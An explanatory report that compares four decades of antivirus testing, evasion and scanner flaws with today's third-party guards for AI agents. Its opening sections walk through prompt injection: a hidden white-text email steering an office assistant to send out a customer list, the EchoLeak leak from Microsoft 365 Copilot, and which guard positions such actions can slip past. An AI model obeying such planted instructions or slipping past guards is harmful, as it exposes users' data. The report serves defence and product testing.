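# What antivirus history predicts for third-party AI agent guardrails

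## What antivirus programs and AI agent guards do

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer and stops them from doing harm. Independent companies have sold it since the 1980s, mostly for operating systems they did not make. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts through tools, such as by reading files, calling online services or sending messages. A younger industry sells agent guards, which are separate from the model and protect an agent by inspecting or controlling its inputs, outputs or actions. Under the testing firm NSS Labs' 2026 definition, "AI protection systems" also operate outside the model, application or agent. A guard is third-party when its maker supplies neither the model nor the agent.

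The antivirus industry has a four-decade history of tests, lawsuits, outages and regulation, while AI agent guards have only a few years of history. The antivirus record is some guide to what will happen to agent guards if the two industries are alike in the ways that shaped antivirus. How alike they are depends first on what the products do.

### One file through an antivirus program

Suppose a Zip archive arrives by email. It contains a Word document, and the document contains a macro (a small embedded program) that carries a virus.

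The antivirus program has to act before the macro runs, so it hooks into the operating system and has requests to open files go through its scanner first. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, explains in *Understanding Defender AV Scans* (2026) that Defender scans files as programs open and close them. It normally doesn't scan inside archives, because unpacking them takes time and may need a password, but it scans the document when the user extracts it.

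HelpSystems' *How does the Trellix virus scanning engine work?* describes how a commercial engine scans a file. The engine first identifies the file's type from its contents, since anyone can rename a file. If that type cannot carry a virus, the engine stops there. If the file is a document, the engine decodes it to reach its macros before searching for signatures, which are stored patterns that each identify one known malicious file or text. It often needs to search only a small part of the file, starting from a known place, which keeps scanning fast.

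A new virus has no signature yet, so the engine uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to detect it. It looks for instructions typical of viruses, such as those that change other files unprompted or start the mail program. To avoid false alarms, it also looks for signs that a program is harmless, such as asking the user before acting. When the engine finds a virus, it computes a checksum, a number derived from the virus's data, and compares this with stored values to identify exactly which virus it is.

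The last step is choosing what to do with the file. A macro virus is easy to clean because the engine can erase the macro and leave the document, but some viruses damage a file beyond repair. The program can also quarantine the file, locking it away so that no other program can open it. Someone can then restore the file if the alarm was false.

Virus writers long ago found ways to evade signatures. Some encrypt the body of the virus, which hides the telltale pattern until the virus runs. Others write polymorphic viruses, which change their appearance with each copy.

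### One email through an agent guard

The attack that most concerns makers of agent guards is prompt injection, in which someone tries to manipulate an agent by placing instructions in text it reads. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in retrieved content such as a web page or email. David C's 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by passing commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data.

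Suppose an AI office assistant has tools to read the inbox, search the customer database and send email. An employee asks it to summarize the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains white text on a white background that tells the assistant to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address.

A guard can first check for attacks at tool registration, when a tool's name, description and technical details become available to the agent. This happens before the employee types anything. The agent reads the tool's description, so an attacker can put instructions there too. In this case none of the three tools is malicious, and the guard finds nothing. The user prompt is an ordinary request, so there is nothing to find there either.

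A guard can also check retrieved content before it enters the model's context. When the inbox tool returns the supplier's message with its hidden instruction, the guard can block the message or strip out the suspicious passage. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, has a separate detector for instructions embedded in tool results.

If the text gets through and the model follows it, the assistant searches the customer database and then calls the mail tool to send the list. A guard can compare each of these tool calls with what the employee asked for. *MAS-Guard* does this only for actions that are not read-only, so it would check the sending but not the database search. A simple rule may be enough. Microsoft illustrates its Agent Control Specification, a format for writing such rules, with an email agent that may not write to outsiders. Just before the mail tool runs, the rule checks the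 recipient's address and denies the call if the recipient is an outsider, without having to determine whether the supplier's message was malicious.

The last stage is the output, the summary that the employee will read. The output can leak data without any call to the mail tool. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, whose instructions looked like a normal request addressed to a human reader. Copilot then put the data in the web address of an image in its answer, and the data leaked when the user's program automatically fetched the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

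Products differ in which of these points they cover. The guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry, a service for building agents, can check user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, though the two tool stages are still in preview. With only the input and output checks switched on, the guard in the example would inspect a harmless request and perhaps a harmless summary, but not the tool call that sends out the customer list. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, guardrails on outputs, including tool calls, take more time and computation than guardrails on inputs, because they must wait for the model and process more data.

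### Where a guard sits

An antivirus scanner gets most of its coverage from one place, the operating system's handling of files. Agent guards have no such obvious place to run. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared the positions of existing controls and found that a control can check only the actions that pass through its position. They tested this on running agents for four of the fifteen routes an action can take, and derived the rest from the designs. The table follows their analysis for the library, the gateway and the operating-system component.

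| Position | What the guard can inspect | What can go around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API proxy, between the agent and the model | Prompts, retrieved text, the model's replies and the tool calls it proposes | Whatever the agent's own code does after the reply arrives |
| Library inside the agent | Tool names, arguments and, in some designs, the history of the session | Files or connections that a tool's code opens directly; processes that keep running after the call ends |
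| Gateway for tool connections | The full content of each request that passes through it | Tools that run locally; direct network connections |
| Endpoint component in the operating system | File paths, network addresses and the processes using them | Actions that stay inside the agent's own process |

The operating-system component covers the most routes but provides the least information about what the activity means. It can record that a program opened a connection, but not which tool or task the connection belonged to. A browser component can monitor pages and forms in detail, but nothing outside the browser. Antivirus makers already know the endpoint well, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* that Bitdefender has released a free agent guard for Macs.

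### Two rates, and what they leave out

Vendors and testers of both kinds of product describe performance with two figures:

detection rate = attacks caught ÷ all attacks in the test

false positive rate = harmless items wrongly flagged ÷ all harmless items in the test

A guard's detection rate and false positive rate are useful only together, because blocking everything gives a detection rate of 100% and blocking nothing gives a false positive rate of zero. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so a vendor can move the threshold to improve one rate, but this worsens the other.

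A guard's detection rate and false positive rate can be misleading even when reported together, because real attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 emails, ten of which contain an injection, and its guard has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless emails, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they take many steps. If a task involves 50 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will be interrupted at least once.

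A high detection rate also gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the guard, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance can be much lower if the attacker keeps sending the same failed message, or well above 63% if the attacker learns from each failure.

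In the June 2026 draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members are security vendors and testing labs, distinguishes detecting an attack from preventing it. A guard that logs an outgoing customer list but doesn't block it has detected the attack without preventing it.

### What the two industries share

Antivirus programs and AI agent guards both face opponents who study the product. Someone who writes a polymorphic virus and someone who words an email to get past Microsoft's classifier both keep the harmful effect and change whatever the detector looks for.

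Buyers in both markets have trouble telling a good product from a bad one. A company that suffers no breach cannot easily know whether its guard worked or nobody attacked. Public records help little so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that practitioners surveyed by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, had ranked prompt injection as the top risk for the third year running. By recorded incidents alone, it would not make the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to hold these attacks off, so that few reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were uncommon. David C warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection rather than reduce it.

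Antivirus scanners and agent guards must be able to read whatever they check, such as a computer's files or an agent's mail. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either gains privileged access, and a false alarm from either can halt legitimate work.

Antivirus and guardrail vendors may both have to compete with the platform owner, the company whose system they protect and must plug into. Microsoft includes Defender in Windows at no extra charge, and Lawrence says Defender doesn't need to nag users to prove its value, unlike some subscription products. Microsoft also offers its own guardrails for agents built in Foundry. Open interfaces would make outside vendors less dependent on the platform owner. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* tries to provide one by defining how agent platforms expose points where outside safety policies can take effect.

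### Where the comparison may fail

Four differences could spoil any prediction from antivirus history, and the evidence in later sections will have to test each of them.

Virus signatures work because copies of a virus share a recognisable pattern, and even polymorphic viruses are programs that a scanner can take apart. But an attacker can word the same instruction to an agent in endless ways, which is why David C distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases. This is a serious problem for guards that check text. It matters less for guards that check actions, because they can detect that an email is going to an outside address however the attacker worded the request.

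Agents also behave differently from run to run. The same email may hijack an assistant on one run and fail on the next, with nothing changed. In its draft, AMTSO therefore asks testers to repeat runs where this matters and to report the spread of outcomes, because a single pass or fail would hide it. Antivirus testers have met malware that behaves inconsistently, but they could usually expect a file to do the same thing each time they ran it on the same machine.

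The guard is often itself a language model. Llama Guard, for example, is a widely used family of small language models tuned to classify text. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard judges a command that deletes every file by the surrounding text, not by the fact that the deletion is irreversible. An attacker may therefore be able to write text that influences the guard as well as the agent. Rule-based guards, like the one that checks a recipient's address, do not have this weakness.

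Finally, the protected model may refuse an attack by itself. AMTSO calls this model refusal and wants testers to record it separately from the guard's actions. Suppose that in a test of 100 attacks, the model refuses 80 and the guard stops ten of the other 20. The user is safe in 90 cases, but the guard is responsible for only ten of them, which is half of the attacks the model didn't refuse. A vendor who advertises "90% protection" would mostly be describing the work of the model's developer. If models get better at refusing, the guard could stop fewer attacks without getting any worse.

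### How the forecasts work

Each forecast drawn from this comparison has a deadline, a probability, and a claim specific enough for two readers to agree on whether it came true. Probabilities marked "own judgement" come from weighing the evidence, not from a published model or survey. About seven in ten forecasts given a probability of 70% should come true, so one failure proves little. For that reason, each forecast also comes with a list of what would count against it, including evidence that could appear before the deadline.

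## 1984–2014: from virus signatures to behaviour detection, and the tests that followed

### The first signature and Cohen's proof

Signature scanning is older than the antivirus industry. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes an example virus that puts the line "1234567" at the start of every program it infects, so that it can skip those it has already infected. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, described a modified run command that reads a program's first line and refuses to start the program if the line is "1234567". He also explained that an attacker could get round this defence by changing the line to "123456".

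Commercial scanners worked on the same principle, using patterns taken from virus code. An analyst studied a captured copy of a virus, picked a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy but probably not in clean programs, and added it to the signatures the vendor sent to customers.

Cohen's 1984 paper also proves that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without ever making a mistake. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, the version that appeared in the journal *Computers & Security*, defines a virus as a program that infects others by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. It doesn't have to do any damage. The proof goes like this:

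1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D answers "virus" if that program infects others and "not a virus" if it doesn't.
2. An attacker writes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which runs D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong.
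5. D is wrong about CV whatever it answers, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) points out that this is practically the same argument as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Cohen extended the result to detection by behaviour, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler meets the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only if someone gives it that version's source code. To identify which inputs trigger infection, a monitor would have to judge them by their appearance, and the first proof shows that it cannot always do this correctly.

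The proof still allows a detector that catches a particular virus, as the check for 1234567 does, or one that makes some mistakes. For instance, a detector could flag every program that tries to run a virus detector. Cohen expected defenders to accept false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. The only provably safe policy in the 1987 paper is "isolationism", in which users share nothing.

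In 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed that even a single known virus can be impossible to detect perfectly. 3OHA explains their construction, a virus whose copies can carry any subroutine, including a detector built to catch it. For every detector, some copy runs that detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it clean. So even a vendor that has a sample of the virus cannot always build a detector that catches every copy without false alarms.

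Few real viruses carry a scanner inside them, but an attacker can do by hand what CV does automatically, by buying the product, running it on a new virus and changing the virus until the product raises no alarm. Anyone who can test emails on an agent guard before sending one has the same advantage. The proof doesn't show how often this works, so it gives no basis for forecasting any product's detection rate.

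### Viruses that changed with each copy

Cohen's 1984 paper describes a virus that inserts random, useless statements between its own whenever it copies itself. If each of 30 gaps has a 50% chance of receiving a statement, there are over a billion possible arrangements, even without counting differences in the inserted statements. A signature that spans several statements will miss most of the copies.

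Virus writers developed polymorphic viruses in stages. Cascade, from the late 1980s, encrypted most of its code but had to leave a short decryption routine readable, and scanners used that routine as the signature. In 1990 a virus known as 1260 avoided this by varying the decryption routine too, reordering its instructions and adding others that did nothing. By 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger was distributing the Mutation Engine, a component that other authors could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic with much less skill than before.

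Vendors responded with emulation. The scanner runs the start of a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no harm. A polymorphic virus must decrypt its real code before running it, so that code eventually appears in the simulated memory, where the scanner can search for an ordinary signature. But users won't wait minutes for a file to open, so the emulator has to stop at some point, and a virus can run pointless instructions until it does. A virus can also check whether it is in a simulation and, if so, do nothing harmful.

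Heuristics and broader signatures dealt with viruses that nobody had captured yet. *The WildList* (Bontchev, 1999) gives the example of VirusScan, a Network Associates scanner that had generic routines for whole families of macro viruses. It could remove a new variant without anyone sending the company a sample, but it could no longer tell exactly which variant it had found.

### From virus collections to the WildList

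In the first product comparisons, reviewers ran each scanner over thousands of virus files and counted the detections. Most of the files were what researchers called "zoo" viruses, which had never infected an ordinary user's computer. A vendor could improve its score by adding signatures for viruses that no customer would ever encounter, and missing one of the few common viruses lowered the score by only a fraction of a percent.

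According to the vendor Kaspersky, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in July 1993 to track which viruses were spreading. Volunteers around the world sent in monthly reports. According to Virus Bulletin's *WildLists*, a virus counted as "in the wild" once two or more volunteers had reported it. The list did not measure how common each virus was, and in *The WildList*, Wells (1997) warned readers not to treat it as a ranking.

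The magazine Virus Bulletin created its VB100 award in 1998, based on the WildList. To earn it, a product had to detect every virus on the list and raise no false alarms on clean files. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* recalls the derision Microsoft's OneCare faced when it failed a WildList test in 2007. The list was short and covered only known, confirmed threats. Vendors could get it and prepare for the test, so a pass showed little about how a product would handle a new virus.

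The WildList had serious gaps even as a record of what was spreading. Bontchev, himself one of its reporters, argued that users mostly report viruses that their antivirus program can't handle. Alan Solomon, who ran a British antivirus company, had tested this with a variant of the Cascade virus that people thought was extinct because reports of it had stopped. When he released a version of his product that could no longer remove the variant, his company began receiving a lot of reports. The variant had been spreading all along, but users hadn't reported it because their antivirus products were removing it.

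Bontchev also gives the example of Groov, a macro virus that uploaded a small file to his employer's servers whenever it replicated. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, which Bontchev took as evidence of tens of thousands of infected machines. In the same period it received two reports with a sample attached, the only kind the WildList accepted.

The list also depended heavily on the companies whose products it helped to test. In WildList Organization's *The WildList* (1994), Solomon, Eugene Kaspersky and other reporters are listed beside their own products. Bontchev suspected that some vendors avoided reporting viruses that their current version missed. The evidence came from ColdApe, another macro virus, which emailed the editor of Virus Bulletin every time it replicated. After almost 15 weeks the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites, many of them customers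 of large vendors, yet no other reporter had reported the virus. This supports his suspicion, but the customers may simply never have told their vendors about it.

By 2007 the list was badly out of date. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, calculated that it had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995. Only 11 of its 84 listed reporters had anything to report in May 2007. Each issue came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and many testers used an issue that was three months old, so some samples were five months old by the time they were used in a test. The list also accepted only malware that copies itself, but according to Panda Software, 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 consisted of Trojan horses, which pose as useful programs and don't copy themselves.

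Marx and Dessmann worked for AV-Test, a German lab that had its own testing methods to offer, but their figures came from the published lists and anyone could check them. The list still had defenders, including Landesman (2007), who called it "more pertinent than ever" in *The wild WildList*. Virus Bulletin eventually changed its VB100 award instead of dropping it. According to the antivirus maker Emsisoft (2026), the award now checks that a product's static scanning recognises at least 75% of recent, common Windows malware.

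### Too many samples for signatures

AV-TEST's counts show why analysts could not write signatures fast enough. The figures for 2004 to 2007 are Marx and Dessmann's monthly numbers, the 2019 total comes from AV-TEST's *Facts & Analyses on the Threat Scenario* (2020), and the latest rate comes from AV-TEST's *Malware*.

| Period | New samples, as published | Approximate number per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
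| End of 2004 | 10,000 a month | 330 |
| End of 2006 | 100,000 a month | 3,300 |
| Mid-2007 | 225,000 a month | 7,500 |
| 2019 | 114.3 million in the year | 313,000 |
| Latest rate | Over 450,000 a day | 450,000 |

These are counts of distinct files, and the latest figure includes "potentially unwanted" programs that are not clearly malicious. The number of malware families is far smaller. Most of the growth came from criminals automatically repacking or slightly altering the same program so that each victim received a different file. AV-TEST attributes part of the growth to antivirus products, which caught known files so well that attackers needed a constant supply of new ones.

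A signature for one file is nearly useless if the attacker uses that file only once. Vendors shortened the wait for updates from months to hours, but they also needed detection methods that didn't depend on having seen the file before.

One was behaviour monitoring, in which the product lets a program run and watches what it does to the system, for example whether it encrypts many documents in a row or installs itself to start with Windows. If the actions look malicious, the product stops the program and tries to undo the changes. Cohen had sketched the idea in 1984 as an alarm for events that are rare in normal use, and had also seen that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Another weakness is that the malware is already running by the time the monitor has enough evidence.

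The other was cloud reputation. When a scanner finds an unfamiliar file, it sends a fingerprint of the file to the vendor's servers, which can look up how many customers have it, when it first appeared and who signed it. A program that appeared an hour ago on three computers is more suspicious than one that a million people have used for years. Reputation works against constant repacking because every repacked file is new and rare. But a small developer's latest release is also new and rare, so it can look suspicious too. Keeping some of the detection rules on the servers also hides them from attackers, although attackers can still submit files and see whether they are flagged.

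### Frozen signatures and the Consumer Reports dispute

The WildList could not show how well products handled new malware. Testing labs tried to measure this with retrospective tests. The lab stops updating a product on a certain date, collects malware that first appears after that date, and scans it with the outdated product. The product can detect this malware only by methods that don't need a specific signature for it.

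In its *Proactive/retrospective test* (2010), the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives stopped updating 15 antivirus products on 16 August, then used them to scan malware that appeared from 17 to 24 August. The products had no internet connection, and the lab did not run the files. Detection rates ranged from 37% for PC Tools to 62% for G Data. Panda came second with 61%, but it was one of four products with "many" false alarms.

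After one week, heuristics and generic signatures alone missed about 40% to 60% of new samples. Five vendors, including McAfee and Trend Micro, declined to appear in the report. Some vendors argued that the test was unfair to products that relied on the cloud, because no real customer would switch it off.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* dealt with part of this objection by running the malware that the scanners had missed, so that behaviour monitoring could act, though it still allowed no cloud connection. Scores now ranged from 57% to 98%. Bitdefender rose from 54% in 2010 to 98%, and Kaspersky from 59% to 97%. These gains are large, but they don't measure the effect of behaviour monitoring exactly, because the samples differed. Some products also raised their scores by asking the user what to do. eScan scored 85%, but it blocked only 71% of the samples by itself and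 received half credit for another 29%, where it left the decision to the user.

The lab called the complaint about the cloud "a marketing excuse". It had found that some cloud-dependent products still missed a number of the samples several weeks later, even with the cloud switched on. It said that cloud services mostly listed known malware, and pointed out that many companies blocked the connection to them.

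In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports had tried a more direct way of getting malware that no vendor had seen. It hired the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators to make about 5,500 new variants of known viruses for a test of a dozen antivirus programs.

Vendors, including McAfee, objected strongly. The industry had a long-standing taboo against writing viruses, partly because they might escape and partly because of persistent rumours that antivirus companies wrote viruses to create demand for their products. Vendors also saw no need to create new viruses when a retrospective test could use real ones. And if a laboratory's variants did not resemble what criminals would produce, which was possible, the scores would depend more on how the laboratory altered viruses than on how well the products protected users.

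Defenders of Consumer Reports replied that criminals made variants every day and that buyers need to know how a product handles them. The magazine had kept its variants in the laboratory. Retrospective tests also have a bias, because they can include only malware that somebody has already noticed and collected. The stealthiest samples are therefore the most likely to be missing.

The fear that the variants would add to the virus problem seems weak, because AV-Test's figures show that 5,500 variants amounted to less than two days' worth of new samples at the rate of late 2006. The objection that the variants might not be realistic was much stronger, because nobody could show that they matched real attacks. Realism is a bigger problem for testers of agent guards, who have to write most of their attacks themselves because so few prompt injection incidents have been recorded.

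In 2007 researchers from almost all the antivirus companies met a few testers in Reykjavik to argue about testing methods. According to one participant, whom Marx and Dessmann quote, they agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer showed how well a product protects users. Vendors and labs founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) the next year.

AMTSO's *Documents* archive lists eight guidance papers from the organisation's first three years. The earliest, from 2008, covers dynamic testing, in which the tester runs the malware. Papers from 2009 cover cloud products and how to check that samples are malicious. *Issues Involved in Creation of Samples*, from the same year, addresses the question that Consumer Reports had raised. In 2010 AMTSO added guidelines on false positives and whole-product tests. Vendors helped write this guidance on testing their own products,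 and their involvement has itself caused disputes.

### Live tests of the whole product

A whole-product test measures whether a product protects the user, whichever part of it stops the attack. *NSS Labs Endpoint Protection Test Results*, from the security company Rapid7, describes an early one from 2009. Each day for 17 days, NSS Labs updated the products and tested them against a new list of web addresses that served malware. A product could block the malware during the download or when it ran. Trend Micro stopped 96.4% and Kaspersky 87.8%, while most of the big consumer brands averaged closer to 80%. Rapid7 noted that the highest-scoring products all used cloud-backed signatures.

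AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test August-November 2010* (2010) reports a larger version, with 1,968 cases, run in the same months as the lab's 2010 retrospective test. Each product had its own physical computer with a live internet connection, and the lab updated the product before every case. The computer then visited a malicious web page that the lab's crawler had just found. If the malware ran, the lab waited several minutes to give behaviour monitoring time to react. The product passed if the malware was no longer running and had made no significant changes.

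Ten vendors had products in both tests:

| Vendor | Frozen signatures, no internet, files not run | Live whole-product test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-Secure | 56% | 98.9% |
| Symantec | 51% | 98.9% |
| Avira | 59% | 98.7% |
| Kaspersky | 59% | 98.3% |
| G Data | 62% | 97.7% |
| Panda | 61% | 96.7% |
| Avast | 43% | 96.4% |
| ESET | 56% | 96.1% |
| PC Tools | 37% | 95.8% |
| Bitdefender | 54% | 95.2% |

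The average is 54% in the first column and 97% in the second. Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests rather than from the extra layers of protection. The tests used different samples, and several vendors entered a basic antivirus program in one and a full security suite in the other. Many of the malicious pages in the live test had probably been online long enough for vendors to know about them, whereas every file in the retrospective test was new to the products.

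Still, the products' ranking changed as well as their scores. Symantec was eighth of these ten with frozen signatures and tied for first in the live test. A buyer would have learned little from the retrospective score about which product protected best in ordinary use. A test that covers only an agent guard's text classifier could mislead in the same way, because a guard that misses the injected text but stops the resulting email would get no credit.

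Nobody could repeat a live test exactly to check a disputed result, because web pages disappear and cloud services change by the hour. AV-Comparatives kept logs and gave vendors one to two weeks to challenge each month's findings. The lab looked for malicious pages that ordinary users might come across and did not focus on previously unknown exploits, so a score of 98.9% applied to common threats on the web.

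False alarms were harder to measure in these tests than in a file scan. None of the products wrongly blocked the 100 popular free programs tested. PC Tools and Trend Micro each blocked four harmless sites among the thousand most visited. AV-Comparatives acknowledged that less popular software would have been a better test, because vendors fix false alarms on well-known programs within hours.

### What the products score now

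Antivirus programs now stop nearly all common malware in tests. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer products, each tested on 10,000 recent, widespread malware samples. The lab made the set harder by first removing some of the samples that every product had detected. It scanned the files with each product offline and then online, and ran any that the product had still missed.

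On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online, and they protected the computer in 99.79% of cases once the lab had run the remaining files. Protection during or after execution therefore stopped more than nine in ten of the samples that scanning had missed. Panda relied heavily on the stages after offline scanning, detecting only 56.1% of the samples offline but reaching a final protection rate of 99.17%.

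The products differ more in false alarms than in protection:

| Product | Protection rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-Secure, TotalAV | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft Defender | 99.93% | 3 |
| Malwarebytes | 99.59% | 23 |
| Panda | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 99.09% | 8 |

F-Secure and Kaspersky differ by one sample in 10,000, but F-Secure raised more than nine times as many false alarms. The false alarm counts come from the lab's collection of clean files, so they can be used to compare products but are not false positive rates. The lab lowers a product's award if the product raises more than ten false alarms, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026).

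Ten of the 20 products run on three engines, from Avast, Avira and Bitdefender, so the 20 verdicts are not all independent. The lab also complains that vendors increasingly treat a file as malicious because other vendors do, a habit Marx and Dessmann had mentioned in 2007. In March 2026, 15 of the 20 products flagged the same harmless program, which the lab lists as "Thinkgrinder". Shared engines explain some of that agreement, and vendors copying each other may explain more of it.

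Business products do about as well. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports on tests of 16 products against 400 live cases from March to June. Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic each stopped 99.8% of the cases, and no product raised a false alarm on common business software.

However, the vendors chose the settings for this test. According to AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), CrowdStrike set its product to "Extra Aggressive" and Elastic used an aggressive malware threshold. Elastic had a perfect score in those two months, but was also one of three products with a high rate of false alarms on less common software. Some business products come with every protection feature switched off. A company that keeps the default settings may get much less protection than the product provided in the test.

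### Why targeted attacks still succeed

Serious break-ins have continued despite high test scores. AV-Comparatives mentions two in its announcement of business test results. In March 2026 hackers linked to Iran broke into the medical device maker Stryker and triggered factory resets on more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries. Two months later Foxconn confirmed that the ransomware group Nitrogen had stolen data, allegedly eight terabytes, from its North American factories. The lab doesn't say which antivirus products the two companies used, so neither case is evidence against any particular product.

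One reason is that labs test products against widespread malware, because that is what most users will encounter. AV-Comparatives (2026) cautions that a product scoring 100% has blocked all the widespread samples in one test but may still miss other threats. An attacker targeting one company can write a program and use it only there, so no lab has a copy. In 2020, AV-TEST distinguished automated mass malware from specialised attacks on companies and infrastructure, and said the specialised attacks are almost impossible to count because victims seldom make them public.

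Targeted attackers can also test their malware in advance against the antivirus product their target uses. Rapid7 explained in 2009 how an intruder could identify an organisation's antivirus product from its email headers, and said that editing a few bytes of the intruder's program was usually enough to get past a specific product. Behaviour monitoring and cloud reputation have since made evasion harder, but the attacker still has to beat only the product the target uses.

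Many intruders no longer use malware. Swif, a software vendor, cites a CrowdStrike report in which 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers logged in with valid credentials instead. CrowdStrike sells tools for spotting such intrusions, and the figure covers only what its own products detected, so the share among all attacks could be quite different. Still, the method is effective, because a file scanner may find nothing malicious when an attacker with the necessary authority sends an ordinary administrative command, such as a factory reset. A hijacked AI agent presents the same difficulty, because it sends out a customer list using permissions its owner gave it.

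## 2005–2025: antivirus software as a way in for attackers and a cause of outages

An attacker who cannot evade an antivirus program may be able to break in by exploiting its bugs. Antivirus programs have bugs like any other software, but theirs are unusually dangerous.

Antivirus scanners are exposed to attack partly because they open hostile files automatically. A PDF reader processes a malicious document only if the user opens it, but a scanner may examine the document as soon as it arrives. A scanner also has to parse a huge number of file formats, including archives, packed programs and document types that hardly anyone still uses. A bug in the code for one obscure format exposes every customer, even those who have never used that format. Scanners also need high privileges to read and remove any file on the machine. Part of the scanner often runs in the kernel, the core of the operating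 system, where an attacker who gets in has complete control and an ordinary programming error can crash the computer.

Many of the worst flaws involve memory. A file usually records how much data it contains, and the scanner sets aside memory for it. If the recorded size is false and the scanner doesn't check it, the data can spill into neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can sometimes use the spill to make the scanner run the attacker's instructions with all the scanner's privileges.

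Virus Bulletin's *Sophos vulnerabilities found, patched* (2006) describes an early case. Researchers found two such flaws in how the British vendor Sophos's engine handled CPIO and SIT archives, and Sophos fixed both before the researchers published them.

### Ormandy's review of Sophos

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy examined Sophos's product much more thoroughly in two papers, both called *Sophail*. In the first, from 2011, he responded to vendors' frequent argument that public knowledge of how their products worked would help criminals. He wrote that a security product weakened by close inspection is already flawed, and that secrecy removes the vendor's incentive to improve it. In *Sophos Antivirus Review*, the mailing-list post announcing the paper, Ormandy (2011) said Sophos had promised several changes, including "a real authentication scheme" and a redesign of its defence against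 memory attacks.

The second paper came out in November 2012. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists eight flaws from it and gives them a severity score of 9.7 out of 10. Four were in code that parsed old Visual Basic programs, CAB and RAR archives, and encrypted PDFs. Two others weakened the defences of other software. One Sophos component undermined a Windows feature that makes memory attacks harder, and another effectively disabled a protection in Internet Explorer, so installing the antivirus program could make the browser easier to attack.

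The flaws affected Windows, Mac and Linux. Sophos also licensed its engine to makers of routers and other network devices, whose owners might not have known they were running it. Ormandy showed in *Sophail* that an attacker could take over a computer by sending its user an email, even if the user never opened it.

Sophos first estimated it would need six months to fix a flaw in its updater, then cut this to two months after Ormandy objected. He reported the remaining flaws to the company on 10 September 2012. Its engineers confirmed them within days, but said they didn't have the resources to fix everything in one release. According to Softpedia's *Sophos Addresses Remote Code Execution, Other Vulnerabilities in Antivirus Product*, Sophos released the fixes on 22 October and 5 November, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

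Ormandy accepted that Sophos had good intentions but thought it was poorly equipped to handle even one cooperative researcher. He advised customers to keep its products off important systems. His account of the engineering is damning, but eight weeks was not unusually slow for a response. Project Zero, the Google team he later worked on, gives vendors 90 days by default.

### One engine in 24 Symantec products

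Symantec sold business products under its own name and consumer products under the Norton brand, all with the same core engine. In *how to compromise enterprise endpoint*, Ormandy (2016) reported flaws in that engine and called them "as bad as it gets". The flaws affected the products in their default settings and could be exploited without any action by the user, so a worm could have spread from machine to machine by itself.

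Part of the problem was that Symantec ran its unpacking code in the kernel on Windows. Criminals often compress, or "pack", a malicious program to change its appearance, so a scanner has to unpack it first. Code that does this is complicated and hard to make safe. Symantec had also gone at least seven years without updating the code in its engine that was derived from open-source libraries, although dozens of flaws in those libraries were publicly known.

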